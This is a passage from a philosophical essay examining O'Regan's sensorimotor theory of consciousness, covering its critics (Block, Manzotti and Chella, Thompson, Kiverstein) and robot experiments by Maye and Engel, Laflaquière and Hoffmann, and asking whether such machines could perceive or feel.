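According to O'Regan, Hutto and Myin regard the third premise as a capitulation to intellectualism and would explain consciousness by sensorimotor interaction alone. O'Regan would accept that access involves no representations, but he objects to the idea that an organism could feel just by interacting with its surroundings, without any access to the interaction. He calls this an "organismic" kind of feel and argues that anyone who accepts it is on a slippery slope, because the digestive system, the immune system, plants, guided missiles and thermostats also interact with their surroundings, and surely none of them feel anything. If a defender says that feeling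 begins with learning, flexibility or complexity, O'Regan replies that economies and evolution have those too. If she says that it comes from the brain systems behind emotion and arousal, he asks why activity in those systems should feel like something, and he would ask the same about any other mechanism she named.

The last reply also works against O'Regan, since one can ask why higher-order access should feel like something. He answers that access is what people mean by being conscious of a thing. This is plausible for the absent-minded dishwasher. But most people also say that a crying baby is in pain, without first checking whether it could attend to something else. O'Regan rejects this ordinary usage, though he relies on ordinary usage in the dishwasher's case.

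If consciousness requires higher-order access, as O'Regan holds, then children have less of it than adults, and newborn babies and animals have less still. He calls it an "uncomfortable conclusion" that babies and animals don't consciously feel pain as human adults do, if they feel it at all. He concludes that consciousness is a poor guide to animal rights, or to whether doctors should give babies anaesthetics, and that we should justify these practices in some other way.

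Even more strangely, O'Regan's argument implies that a dishwashing robot that met his conditions would be more conscious of damage to its gripper than a newborn baby is of a needle. This doesn't prove him wrong, but many people will be more certain that the baby feels pain than they are of any of his premises. They could keep his first two premises and replace the third with something that babies and frogs satisfy, but they would then have to answer his question about thermostats, which is a fair one. "Somewhere between a thermostat and a frog" is a poor answer, though hardly worse than O'Regan's position, since he doesn't say how much access is enough.

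### Whether the gap closes

Block agrees with O'Regan that consciousness isn't just sensorimotor activity, but he doubts that laws and access together explain it. He asks why the link between a pattern of behaviour and a feeling should be any less mysterious than the link between a brain state and a feeling. O'Regan replies that we describe ways of interacting in much the same language as experience. For example, "It gives when I press it" sounds like a description of feeling softness. A report on nerve cells doesn't, so anyone who starts from nerve cells needs an extra hypothesis to link them to the feeling.

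Block grants this for softness but thinks it trivial, because dictionaries define "soft" as yielding to pressure, and "feeling" a sponge can simply mean handling it. An experience of handling something that yields has to do with handling and yielding, and Block's own theory implies this too. He therefore doesn't accept that softness supports one theory and colour the other. Both theories can account for softness, but hardly any standard activity goes with red.

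O'Regan bets that the same treatment will eventually work for colour, and the study of singular surfaces is his main progress so far. But even complete success would explain only why red differs from green in the way it does, for a creature that sees both. A commentary on the 2001 article, printed just before O'Brien and Opie's, set a higher standard. If sensorimotor contingencies explain experience, it should follow logically that anything that has mastered them has experiences. Engineers could build the contingencies of driving a Porsche into a robot, and we should then be able to deduce that the robot knows what driving a Porsche feels like. The commentator preferred to stay agnostic about whether even "a very graceful robot" would have such an experience.

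O'Regan's considered response is that his approach defines what we mean by feeling and isn't a theory from which one deduces that there is feeling. Once the definition is clear, he thinks the question behind the gap disappears. He compares this with the history of biology. People once thought that living things must contain a vital spirit. Biologists never found the spirit or a substitute for it. Instead, they broke life down into smaller problems about how organisms interact with their environments and dealt with these one at a time using ordinary physics and chemistry. O'Regan thinks that looking in the brain for whatever generates feeling repeats the vitalists' mistake.

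Block instead compares experience to water. Another liquid could come out of taps and fall from the sky, but it would not be water unless it were H₂O. Block thinks science may likewise find that what all experiences of red share is something underlying a person's behavior. O'Regan answers that life is the better model because experience is a capacity rather than a substance. We can imagine living things made of quite different materials from ours.

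If feeling is like life, a robot that does everything on O'Regan's list feels, and it would be superstitious to ask for more. If feeling is like water, the robot might do everything on the list without feeling, just as another liquid might behave like water without being water. In the 1990s, David Chalmers pointed out a weakness in the comparison with life. Vitalists doubted that physical processes could carry out the functions of life, such as growth and reproduction, and biologists removed the doubt by showing how they do. But someone can grant that a machine could carry out every function and still wonder whether it feels. O'Regan would say that this person has yet to explain what they are wondering about.

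### Building it, and the case for agnosticism

O'Regan defends the fourth premise most briefly. He argued in 2007 that engineers could in principle build access consciousness into a robot, because it is a cognitive capacity that shows itself in behaviour. In 2010 he said that computational processes available to AI and robotics could account for both access and the self. In 2012 he called both very difficult but still saw no logical obstacle. He thinks the sensorimotor approach has already dealt with feel, so in his view nothing else would prevent a robot from feeling.

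The claim that engineers know how to build access is convincing if "access" means using facts in reasoning, planning and speech. But the more clearly a computer could have such access, the easier it is to doubt the third premise, that access makes unfelt softness felt. That premise is stronger if access means the kind of awareness a person has when she notices the sponge, but then it is no longer obvious that engineers know how to build it. O'Regan needs a single meaning of "access" that makes both premises true, and the dishwashing robot is his best attempt to provide one.

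He suspects that people also resist because they feel threatened by the idea that feeling is just a way of interacting with the world, since a machine might interact that way too. He compares this to the start of the twentieth century, when people felt threatened by the idea that life was just chemistry. In his view, they keep the notion of consciousness vague as an unconscious tactic to preserve the last bastion of humanity, and many scientists, including roboticists, do the same. Some people may have this fear, but a discreditable motive doesn't make a belief false. Someone who has spent ten years building a robot may also have motives for thinking that it feels.

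A person can also decline to take sides for reasons other than fear. Stuart (2010), in *Conscious machines*, gives an account of consciousness that centres on the body, as O'Regan's does, but remains agnostic about whether anyone could create consciousness artificially. One reason for agnosticism is that the experiments on substitution and colour compared one feeling with another. The people in them could say what they felt, and nobody doubted that they felt something. No experiment of this kind compares feeling with its absence, which is the comparison needed to find out whether a robot feels.

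Asking a robot whether it feels would not tell us whether it does. O'Regan and Noë wrote in 2001 that a suitable robot would agree that it had experiences. The National Humanities Center's *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011) imagines a robot that is indistinguishable from a human being inside and out, down to the chemistry. Such a robot would insist that it feels, as any of us would. Since only the one who has a feeling can observe it, we should expect the robot to agree whether or not it felt anything.

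The same is true of other people, and O'Regan could fairly ask why we should be agnostic about robots and not about our neighbours. The usual answer is that our neighbours have brains and bodies like ours and came about in the same way, so it is reasonable to extend to them what each of us knows from our own case. A dishwashing robot resembles us only in the respects that O'Regan has picked out, and the dispute is over whether those are the right ones.

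Torrance (2014) describes a realist position on which there is a correct answer to whether a given creature or machine is conscious, even though it may be impossible in principle to know it with any assurance. O'Regan's definition implies that the answer can be known. If being conscious of softness is having higher-order access to one's own squeezing, then testing the dishwashing robot's access thoroughly enough would show whether it felt the sponge.

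## Robots built on the theory and the objection that they copy only its structure

Several researchers have put parts of the sensorimotor theory into machines simpler than O'Regan's dishwashing robot, which nobody has built. These machines learn sensorimotor contingencies by moving and recording what happens. They are good evidence about which kinds of mastery a machine can have, and two of the researchers also drew a conclusion about consciousness from them.

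### Maye and Engel's action histories

In 2011 Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel published a controller for robots in *A discrete computational model of sensorimotor contingencies for object perception*. It treats a sensorimotor contingency as a probability: how likely the robot is to sense something next, given the action it takes and what it has recently done and sensed. If a stands for an action, o for an observation, and h for the number of past steps that count, the probability is:

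P(next o | next a, the last h pairs of a and o)

A robot can estimate such probabilities by counting. Suppose a small robot pushes forward five times against anything it meets, and its only sensor registers contact (1) or no contact (0). A wall gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. A ball rolls away at each touch and the robot needs two pushes to catch up with it, so a ball gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. After ten walls and ten balls, what the robot expects depends on how much it remembers:

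- If it remembers one observation, it has felt contact followed by contact 40 times, always at walls, and contact followed by nothing 20 times, always at balls. It puts the probability of another contact at 40/60, or 2/3.
- If it remembers two observations, it has felt two contacts in a row 30 times with a third following every time, so it puts the probability of another at 1. It has felt a gap and then a contact 10 times with nothing following, so there the probability is 0.

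To choose between actions, the robot also needs a measure of how good each outcome is, and Maye and Engel discuss the role of such "value systems". Suppose contact counts as −1, no contact as +1, and turning away as 0. For the robot that remembers one observation, another push after a contact is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so it turns away from both walls and balls. For the robot with the longer memory, another push is worth −1 at a wall and +1 behind a ball, so it turns away from walls and chases balls.

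Maye and Engel first ran their model in a computer simulation, where the agent came to follow objects. They then used it for object perception in a real robot. A controller of this type makes predictions conditional on its actions, and because it uses them to decide what to do, it also has a modest skill.

*The Sensorimotor Account of Sensory Consciousness* (2016) reviews a family of such experiments and asks whether robots like these could have any form of consciousness. Maye and Engel propose that consciousness starts when an agent, without external prompting, uses its knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies to make predictions, and then uses this ability to structure what it does next. They deny that consciousness needs higher-order thought, so their requirement is much weaker than that of O'Regan, who argued in 2014 that being conscious of something requires a mechanism similar to the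 one in higher-order theories.

Their proposal counts babies as conscious more readily than O'Regan's does. Seven-month-olds will pull a cloth to bring a toy within reach, which seems to meet both conditions. But the ball-chasing robot also seems to meet them if an internal timer starts its outings, even though its knowledge consists of a few fractions. O'Regan would ask why using those fractions should feel like anything. The experiments can't settle that question, because they show only that a machine can make predictions and act on them, and whether this makes it conscious is the point in dispute.

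### Objects, walls and a patchwork eye

The roboticist Alban Laflaquière and his colleagues wanted to know what a "naive" agent could find out if it were told nothing about its body or surroundings. In *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*, Laflaquière and Hemion (2016) define an object, for such an agent, as a set of sensory states joined by movements that reliably lead from one to another. They define it this way because, like MacKay's perceiver with the bottle, an agent that has found one part of an object can predict what a movement will reveal, wherever the object stands.

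Their simplest world is a row of 150 cells, each with a value from 1 to 10. An object is a block of 40 cells that can move but always keeps the same values. The agent has a sensor that covers three neighbouring cells and a motor that slides it along the row. It explores the whole row and stores steps, each made up of a reading, a movement and the reading that followed. A filter keeps only readings with a strong contrast, of which the first scene held 27. The block then moves to create a new scene, and the agent explores again. Whenever it meets a reading it has stored, it makes the stored movement and checks whether the expected reading follows. The probability of a step is the number of scenes in which the check succeeded, divided by the number of scenes explored.

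Steps between two parts of the block succeed in every scene, and steps between the block and its background usually fail once the block has moved. After 350 changes of scene, the block formed a network of seven readings with a probability of 1 for every step between them. The background also formed a network because it stayed still, but a weaker one because the block sometimes hid part of it. When Laflaquière and Hemion gave the background a 5 per cent chance of changing with each scene, only the background's network faded. The method also found three square objects on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, even though they sometimes covered one another.

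*Grounding Perception* (Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues, 2018) describes a companion experiment about the agent's surroundings as a whole. A sensor rotates and measures its distance to a wall, which can take any of 15 positions. If the wall never moved, the agent could predict everything it sensed from its own movements and would have no reason to suppose that anything else existed. Because the wall does move, the agent's readings fall into 15 groups. The agent can move within a group by turning the sensor, but no command takes it from one group to another. This is a very small case of what O'Regan calls insubordinateness, and the agent can find it in its own records.

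*Grounding the Experience of a Visual Field through Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Laflaquière, 2018) examines vision. A dot seen from the corner of the eye excites different cells from a dot in the middle, yet it looks the same. The paper's simulated eye covers 30 by 30 pixels, divided into nine squares of 10 by 10. The central square reports all 100 of its pixels, while each outer square skips every second row and column and reports 25. To keep the computation manageable, the model sorts the central square's input into 50 types and each outer square's into 20. The eye can make eight jumps, each of which moves the central square to where one of its neighbours was.

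If a patch of the picture lies in the right-hand square and the eye jumps right, the patch lands in the centre. By counting how often each central type follows each right-hand type after a given jump, the agent can estimate the probability of the central type given the other two. A high probability indicates that the two signals come from the same patch. The signals don't have to match, since one consists of 100 numbers and the other of 25. In support, Laflaquière cites experiments in which even adults came to perceive visual features differently after experimenters consistently swapped one for another during an eye movement.

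Laflaquière and colleagues write that to master a contingency is to know the corresponding transformation. They also distinguish reacting, in which an agent's input directly determines its response, from perceiving, in which the predicted results of its actions guide its choice. So the bare tracker reacts and the modelling tracker perceives. Taken strictly, the distinction may deny perception to the bees that steered down Srinivasan's corridor by the motion of its walls, which would be a serious drawback.

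By the same definition, the simulated agents are hardly perceivers yet. They have knowledge of what would happen, but they explore at random and what they learn does not improve their behaviour. Their environment is also easy, because it has to stay still while they explore it and an object always gives exactly the same readings. Laflaquière and Hemion say that coping with noise and changes in lighting would be the main step towards using the method on a real robot.

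### A robot that feels the ground through its gait

*Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2018) reports experiments by Hoffmann and others on Puppy, a four-legged robot that had noise from the start. A motor drives each hip, the knees are springy and have no motors, and sensors measure hip and knee angles and the pressure on the feet.

The experimenters used transfer entropy to measure how strongly each motor and sensor affected the others. Transfer entropy is how much knowing one signal's present state improves a prediction of another signal's next state, beyond what the second signal's own past already provides. Suppose a knee is bent half the time, and its past doesn't help predict when. If the knee's position always matches the motor's last command, the transfer entropy from motor to knee is 1 bit. If it matches three times in four, the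 transfer entropy is 0.19 bits, and if it is unrelated to the command, the transfer entropy is 0.

When the motors received random commands, the strongest effects ran from each motor to its own hip. Weaker ones reached the knee and foot of the same leg, and some ran from the hind legs to the front knees. The experimenters had recovered a rough plan of the robot's body from its signals alone. When Puppy used one of its gaits, the pattern changed and the effects became stronger. A gait that turned left depended mostly on the right hind leg, and the strongest effects were also in that leg. Changing the ground from plastic foil to Styrofoam or rubber altered the pattern too, but less than changing the gait. On the grippier surfaces, for example, the left foot landed at a different angle and its pressure sensor responded much less to the motors.

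This matters if the robot has to recognise what it is walking on. Classifiers that used only sensor data were significantly worse at telling surfaces apart than those that also used the gait. Classifiers also did better with a longer stretch of walking than with a single two-second stretch. Hoffmann and Pfeifer connect this with Maye and Engel's work on longer sequences. Over a moment or two, a robot's input mostly reflects its own body, and what it is touching stands out only as the interaction goes on, as with the wall and the ball.

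Puppy's results are good evidence that perceiving depends on knowing what one is doing, but weaker evidence that Puppy has mastery. The transfer entropies describe the contingencies of its body, and the researchers who calculated them, not Puppy, had that knowledge. If a robot recognises rubber from how its knees bend, it has knowledge of contingencies, but this becomes part of a skill only when the robot uses it to decide how to walk.

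### From baby gyms to world models

O'Regan later worked with roboticists on how such skills develop. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre et al., 2019), which he co-wrote, compares robots with babies. One of the robots it discusses, a mechanical dog called AIBO, learned in a playpen how its body worked and what it could do with the things around it. Jacquey and colleagues think the approach is promising but hard to extend beyond a few sensors and actions. To address this, they propose a robot that sets itself goals, such as ringing a bell again after ringing it by accident, and practises until it can reach them.

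Research on babies suggests a better test of mastery than most robots have faced. When a ribbon joined one of their arms to a mobile, two-month-olds moved all four limbs more, three-month-olds moved both arms, and four-month-olds moved only the arm with the ribbon. A robot that has only learned that thrashing about moves the mobile would resemble the two-month-olds. To do better, it would have to discover which movements don't affect the mobile and stop making them.

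Later systems differ more in scale than in principle. V-JEPA 2 uses a large neural network where Laflaquière and Hemion's agent used a table, and it controls a real arm, but it also relies on predicting the results of actions. Anyone who thinks the small robots copied the wrong thing will therefore have the same objection to the larger systems.

### The structure of perceiving and the activity

O'Regan and Noë themselves supply the objection's main premise when they write that "activity in internal representations does not generate the experience of seeing," because seeing is a way of acting. Yet Maye and Engel's robot acts by consulting a stock of probabilities, and Laflaquière's agents do little except build one up. A railway timetable has much of the structure of a railway, but nobody can travel on it. Perhaps a robot with a perfect table of sensorimotor contingencies likewise has the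 structure of perceiving without perceiving anything.

Theories like O'Regan's are meant to replace what Pak calls the "sandwich model", in which the mind does its work between perception and action. A robot that reads its sensors, looks up some probabilities and then moves its motors still seems to fit that model, with sensorimotor contingencies as the step between perception and action.

Manzotti and Chella (2018), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, make a related objection to the theory itself. They think its defenders begin with actions and then shift to knowledge about actions, as Noë does when he says that a perceiver implicitly understands how movement affects stimulation. Why such knowledge "should lead to conscious experience is not clear at all", they write. They consider this a case of a common mistake, in which a theorist picks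 something between plain physics and consciousness, such as information, the body or action, and then describes consciousness in increasingly minimal terms until the two seem to match.

Laflaquière's experiments make the objection stronger. His agents move at random, so an agent that received another's records, including its commands, would end up with the same table without having moved. For these agents, activity is a way of collecting data. The table they build also looks rather like the inner model that the theory was meant to do without, since an engineer could draw a map of the object from seven readings and the distances between them.

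O'Regan can accept some of this. In *Consciousness without inner models?*, Degenaar and O'Regan ask what must be happening in the head to allow for attunement, and a stored table of contingencies is one candidate. Babies store contingencies too. At two months they remember for about a day what kicking does to a mobile, and at three months they remember for about a week. Once they have forgotten, seeing the mobile move can restore the memory without any kicking. If three-month-olds are perceivers, storage can't be what separates a robot from a perceiver.

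### Whether the robot has to be real

A critic could press the objection by arguing that a simulated agent only models perceiving, whereas a physical robot might perceive. Hoffmann and Pfeifer prefer physical robots because there is no "reality gap" between the robot and the world. They think results from the robot Puppy are more credible because its physics and stimulation are real.

This is a good argument about evidence, since nobody programmed Puppy's hind legs to disturb its front knees. But, as with the simulated kitchen, it doesn't show that simulated agents lack mastery. Whether an agent is physical or simulated is also a separate question from whether it has only the structure or also carries out the activity. In the analysis of Puppy, a physical robot walked about while people worked out its contingencies. Laflaquière and Hemion's agent had no physical body, but it made its own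 movements and checked its own predictions against the results. If perceiving is an activity governed by mastery, the simulated agent was in some ways closer to perceiving than Puppy was.

### A recording of a chase

A more serious version of the objection is that the robot, though real, may only store the laws rather than exercise them. A table on a disk in a drawer exercises nothing, and O'Regan and Noë would agree, since they require a perceiver to be exercising mastery at the time. But when the ball-chasing robot pushes, senses a gap and pushes again because of it, it is using the table in a loop that includes its wheels and sensor. The sandwich comparison fails here as well, because what the robot senses next depends on what it has just done.

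A replay test can separate the structure from the activity more sharply. Suppose engineers record what the tracker's camera receives during a chase, as the error falls from 80 pixels to 40, 20 and 10. Later they disconnect the motors, put the controller back in its starting state and play it the recording. The controller goes through the same states as before and issues the same commands. But if the engineers reverse its commands when the error reaches 40, the recording still goes on to 20, whereas in a real chase the error would have grown to 60. During the replay, the controller's input doesn't depend on its actions, so it has no sensorimotor contingencies to exercise.

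If perceiving is literally an activity, the controller perceives during the chase but not during the replay, although nothing inside it differs. This view is consistent and gives the objection a clear target, but it has an awkward consequence for people. Someone who has become paralysed might happen to receive exactly the input she would have received if her movements had worked. Her input doesn't depend on her commands either, so the view implies that she doesn't perceive, whereas O'Regan and Noë say that she can see.

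Defenders of the objection could point out that the paralysed woman once controlled her input, but so did the replayed controller. O'Regan's later remarks about a brain in a vat also suggest that present activity isn't required, because they make experience depend on the laws that the brain registers. So anyone who uses the objection to rule out the controller has to name something other than present activity that the woman has and the controller lacks. The objection is sound against models that nobody is running, but it fails against a robot in the middle of a chase, which has both the structure and the activity.

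### Manzotti and Chella's charge of circularity

A robot's motors might turn its camera a thousand times without the robot ever having done anything, in the sense in which a person does things. Manzotti and Chella argue that the theory needs this richer sense of "doing" and can't explain it:

1. According to the theory, perceiving is a way of acting.
2. An action differs from a mere movement in that a subject with intentions and understanding performs it.
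3. A subject with intentions and understanding is a conscious subject.
4. So the theory explains consciousness by something that already includes it.

They apply the same argument to bodies. A washing machine reacts to its surroundings, takes things in, processes them and expels them. If it doesn't have a body in the relevant sense, they suspect this is because there is no subject whose body it could be. On this view, the robots have contingencies, tables and wheels, but there is no subject for whom any of this is perception.

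The theory's definition of a sensorimotor contingency requires much less than the second step does. It requires only a difference between changes that come from the agent's own commands and changes that don't. Laflaquière's rotating sensor can detect that difference in its records, because some of its readings change when it turns and others when the wall moves. Maye and Engel's condition that the agent itself should initiate its predictions adds a little more, but it doesn't mention a subject either. A washing machine that slows its drum when it detects an unbalanced load does have at least one sensorimotor contingency. O'Regan and Noë could accept this, since they grant that a missile has mastery of a kind.

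The third step is doubtful too. A robot that turns left because it predicts that turning left will uncover a cup has something that works like an intention, but whether the robot is conscious is an open question. O'Regan likewise treats the self and higher-order access as cognitive capacities. He isn't assuming what he sets out to prove, though he may be wrong that these capacities are enough for feel.

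So the theory can avoid the circularity by using a thin notion of action. But then Manzotti and Chella's other complaint applies again, because it is hard to see why action in the thin sense should involve any experience. O'Regan's attempt to close this gap in the argument rests on his claim about what we mean by "feel".

Manzotti and Chella's own proposal has a similar gap. They suggest that a person's experience of a yellow banana is the banana itself. The banana is yellow and bent, unlike anything in her head, and it has the effects on her behaviour that an experience ought to have. A conscious robot would then be a machine whose body let objects affect its behaviour in the way that human bodies do. But a banana can also affect a supermarket's scales. Manzotti and Chella say that experience consists of the objects responsible for what a body does, so they have to explain why the banana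 is an experience for the person and not for the scales. If they answer that only the person is a subject, their explanation is circular in the way they described.

### Is the theory a kind of functionalism?

Functionalists believe something close to the view that experience requires only the right structure. If that view is correct, copying only structure is no shortcoming in a robot. O'Regan and Noë agree with functionalists that it doesn't matter what an agent is made of, and differ from classical functionalism only in adding that sensorimotor laws depend on the body.

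That addition is compatible with functionalism in a broad sense, which counts what happens at the sensors and motors as part of a state's role. The role of the ball-chasing robot's expectation of a gap includes a wheel, a bumper and a ball. Replacing the bumper with a camera would change the contingencies and therefore the role. Laflaquière and Hemion make the same point about objects. An agent with a tactile sensor and an agent with a visual one would build different networks for the same object.

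The addition does conflict with computational functionalism, which makes experience depend only on computations. The replayed controller performs the same computations as it did during the chase, so a computational functionalist should say that its experience, if any, is also the same. Under a broad functionalism that includes the body and the world, its experience could be different. O'Regan and Noë's 2001 statement that the body matters aligns them with broad functionalism, while O'Regan's later view of the brain in a vat brings him close to computational functionalism.

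Manzotti and Chella reject functionalism in any form. They argue that it describes a system the same way whether the system is made of neurons or electronic switches, and whether or not it is conscious, so it must leave consciousness out. The first claim is true, and functionalists accept it. The second assumes that two systems could have all the same functions while only one was conscious, which functionalists deny. Manzotti and Chella's examples of machines without consciousness are Siri and Google Assistant, but neither has anything like the functions of a person. Manzotti and Chella also allow that a functionalist engineer might build a conscious robot, because the robot will have a physical structure that goes beyond the engineer's theory of it.

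*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts objections to digital consciousness partly by their force. Some count against computational functionalism but leave open that a digital system could be conscious, while others are obstacles to digital consciousness itself. The objection from structure is of the first, milder kind. If it succeeds, running the right program is not enough for perception, and a table of contingencies on a server perceives nothing. But the same program could still control a robot that pushes balls and feels them roll away, and the objection gives no reason why the controller could not be an ordinary computer.

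## The lived body and concern: objections from phenomenology

Manzotti and Chella doubted that a robot's activity could be perception if there was no subject to do the perceiving. Phenomenologists describe such a subject as being aware of its own body while it acts and caring how things turn out. A robot that chases balls may lack both features. That could mean that it has no mastery, that it has mastery without feel, or only that engineers have not yet built these features into it.

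### The body one acts from

Descartes thought the self was closely joined to the body but distinct from it. Merleau-Ponty answered that "I am my body", meaning that whatever perceives and acts is already bodily, not that he was just a complicated physical object. Someone who reaches for a teacup reaches for something to drink from, which is near or far, to the left or to the right, in relation to her. She doesn't first locate the cup and her hand in the room and then steer one towards the other.

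Thompson's *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* draws on Merleau-Ponty and Husserl to describe the lived body as the "here" from which everything else appears at some distance and angle. The body is also present in perception as what Husserl called an "I can". The far side of a cup seems to be there because the perceiver could turn the cup or walk round it. This is close to counterfactual knowledge, but Husserl is describing how such knowledge is present in experience. The lived body can also extend beyond the skin. Merleau-Ponty thought a blind man's stick becomes part of the body he perceives with.

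When a person picks up a hot cup, she feels the heat in her fingers but perceives the cup. If her right hand then touches her left, she at first feels the left hand as a thing with a shape and a temperature. A moment later, the left hand may feel the right. The hands can swap the roles of touching and being touched, though neither can have both roles at once, and nothing else she touches can swap roles with her hand in this way.

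Psychologists and philosophers use "body image" for the body as a person attends to it, for example in a mirror, and "body schema" for the processes that organise her posture and movement without her awareness. Thompson thinks these terms leave out the most common kind of bodily experience. A person absorbed in pouring tea isn't looking at her arm or thinking about it, yet she experiences the pouring as something she is doing. He calls this pre-reflective bodily self-consciousness, because it doesn't depend on her reflecting on herself.

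### Thompson's argument

Thompson thinks that O'Regan and his colleagues have explained a good deal about perception but have left out the perceiver. His argument has five steps:

1. Sensorimotor theory explains perceptual experience by the perceiver's knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies.
2. Knowledge needs a knower, so the theory needs an account of what makes something an agent.
3. Someone who consciously perceives a thing also experiences her own perceiving, without making it an object of attention.
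4. Neither mastery nor bodiliness, grabbiness and access explains this experience.
5. So the theory is incomplete until it explains both agency and bodily self-consciousness.

Thompson explains agency by autonomy, so he denies that the missile has any real mastery. This argument depends on the enactivist claim that a system needs goals of its own, which the conscript's skill at shooting makes doubtful. He uses bodily self-consciousness to explain what makes an experience the perceiver's own, and doesn't make it a separate condition of mastery. It would be a bad condition, because much of what O'Regan and Noë call mastery belongs to the body schema, which by definition works without awareness. A robot without bodily self-consciousness could still have that part of mastery.

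The argument is more threatening to O'Regan's account of feel. In 2002 Myin and O'Regan tried to explain why an experience is always somebody's. On their view, a woman becomes conscious of a carpet's woolly red by directing all her abilities at it, so that it becomes her own project. Thompson accepts that this explains how the carpet becomes available to her, but he thinks it doesn't explain why she also experiences her seeing of the carpet, and experiences it as hers.

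O'Regan could answer that the perceiver is ready to turn her attention to her own seeing at any moment, and that her awareness of it consists in this readiness. He says something similar about feeling at home in one's living room. Thompson asks whether there is anything it is like to be ready in this way. If there isn't, O'Regan is using an unconscious disposition to explain something that seems to be going on now. If there is, he still has to explain that feeling.

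This is a difficulty, but the third step is also hard to check. A person who asks herself whether she was aware of pouring the tea turns her attention to it by asking. She will therefore always find the awareness there, just as anyone who opens a fridge to check the light will find it on.

One of Block's cases comes closer to a test. Someone deep in conversation suddenly notices a drill that has been rattling outside. Block thinks she was hearing it all along, while O'Regan and Noë think she didn't hear it until she noticed it. Thompson objects that both descriptions treat noticing as an abrupt change. Following Husserl, he describes the noise as affecting her faintly at first, then drawing her attention more and more strongly until she turns to it. On this description, she lived through the sound before she picked it out. He adds that she could have used it throughout, so this isn't a case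 of experience without access.

Sound could exert a gradual pull of this kind on a robot. Each second of drilling might add a little to a running total, so that the robot first raises its voice, then breaks off its sentence, and finally goes to shut the window. That would resemble Husserl's description more closely than a bumper switch does, but it wouldn't establish that the robot lived through the sound. People also raise their voices over noises they say they hadn't noticed, and O'Regan could treat this as using the sound without being conscious of it, like washing up while watching television.

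### A robot's model of its own body

Some of what phenomenologists describe has a simple counterpart in machines such as the two tracking cameras, though nobody would conclude that either camera is aware of its body. The bare tracker registers how far a football lies from where the camera is pointing, so it has a "here" without locating itself on a map. The modelling tracker's predictions about steps it could take correspond to the "I can".

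The philosopher Dorothée Legrand, whose account Thompson adopts, adds a further requirement. She holds that people experience the body as the place where perception and action meet, which requires a match between an intention, the movement it leads to, and the sensory results of that movement, both inside and outside the body. Suppose a robot sets out to raise its gripper by 10 centimetres. Its joint sensors register a rise of 10 centimetres, and its camera shows a gripper rising by the same amount at the same moment. If another robot's identical gripper rises 10 centimetres half a second later, the timing doesn't fit and the joint sensors register no second movement, so the robot can tell which gripper is its own.

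But a robot that does this is identifying its body as one object among others. Thompson says that a person who grasps a bottle doesn't have to identify the grasping as hers. She might wonder whose hand she sees in a mirror, but not who is feeling the bottle. An engineer could remove the identification by making any mismatch stop the arm, without recording which gripper belongs to which robot. That robot would make no mistakes about whose body was whose, but only because it didn't represent its body at all, so it would hardly be aware of its body.

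*A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007) suggests a way between these two designs. It describes CRONOS, a robot functionally similar to a human being, whose builders gave it one internal model of itself and another of the world. The robot is meant to work out what it could do by letting the two models interact, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. The self-model might also be "transparent" in the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's sense, meaning that the system using it cannot recognise it as a model. Metzinger thinks people have a sense of self because they take the contents of such a model to be themselves.

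This suits the third step of the argument, because a system with a transparent self-model wouldn't have to pick itself out. But transparency is very easy to achieve, since even a thermostat can't recognise its temperature reading as a reading. Transparency therefore has to accompany a rich model of the body and its abilities, and it is an open question whether even that combination would involve any experience. *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* claims only that such a model might be a useful analogue of a conscious entity.

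A robot can therefore have the structure of bodily self-awareness, as far as anyone has spelled it out. It may lack the experience, but bodily self-consciousness is itself an experience, so it can't explain why there is any experience at all. Thompson reports that Susan Hurley and Noë, in a joint 2003 paper, admitted that the sensorimotor account can't explain this either. They were explaining why an agent's experience has one character rather than another, and they assumed that the agent had experience. Thompson's objection shows that O'Regan's list of properties leaves out part of human experience, but it doesn't show that a robot with everything on the list and a model of its body would feel nothing.

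### Whether a robot could have a subjective point of view

Kiverstein, in *Consciousness, the Minimal Self, and Brain*, agrees that every experience includes a minimal sense of self. A person senses that she perceives things from her own perspective and that her thoughts are her own. He thinks this sense can't depend on having concepts of experience, because animals and infants also have a subjective mental life but probably think about their experiences little, if at all.

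Kiverstein distinguishes being conscious of something in particular, such as a siren, from being a conscious creature at all. Theories he calls localist cover the brain activity behind particular experiences, but not what makes the creature conscious. He thinks they therefore leave out the sense of self. Holist theories cover how the two kinds of consciousness depend on each other, and explain this in terms of coordinated activity between widely separated parts of the brain. He argues that a holist theory of the brain can be combined with a sensorimotor account of experience.

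O'Regan's case for robots is rather like a localist theory, in that it begins with softness and red, goes on to presence, and adds a self near the end. If Kiverstein is right, an engineer can't give a robot the quality of softness and later add a subject who feels it. O'Regan would partly agree, since he thinks that only a self with access consciously feels anything. But he means a cognitive and social self, which a newborn baby has hardly begun to develop. A robot could have that kind of self, and talk intelligently about what it was doing, without having the basic point of view that Kiverstein attributes to the baby.

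Two of Kiverstein's remarks about brains also support the possibility of a conscious robot. He thinks that explanations in neuroscience are functional, because scientists usually identify a neural state by what it contributes to some task. If a certain coordination of activity makes a creature conscious, a machine made of different parts might achieve it too. He also considers the argument that experience must be something over and above the brain because we can conceive of a working brain without it, and he rejects its conclusion. Likewise, being able to conceive of a robot without a point of view is no better reason to conclude that it lacks one. His account implies that engineers would have to build a conscious creature before they could give it particular feelings, but nobody yet knows what coordination would make it conscious.

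### Hammers, doors and relevance

Phenomenologists also object that a machine has no stake in what it perceives. The argument starts from Martin Heidegger's description of tools. He thought that a hammer makes sense to a carpenter at work together with the nails, the boards, her skill, and the house she is building, and that she doesn't first experience a lump of metal and wood and then assign it a function. He called this way of encountering things "readiness-to-hand".

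In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Hubert Dreyfus (2007) thinks Heidegger should deny that a hammer lying in a drawer is ready-to-hand, because equipment in use is an invitation to act, not an object with a special feature. Similarly, someone absorbed in leaving a room goes out without experiencing the door.

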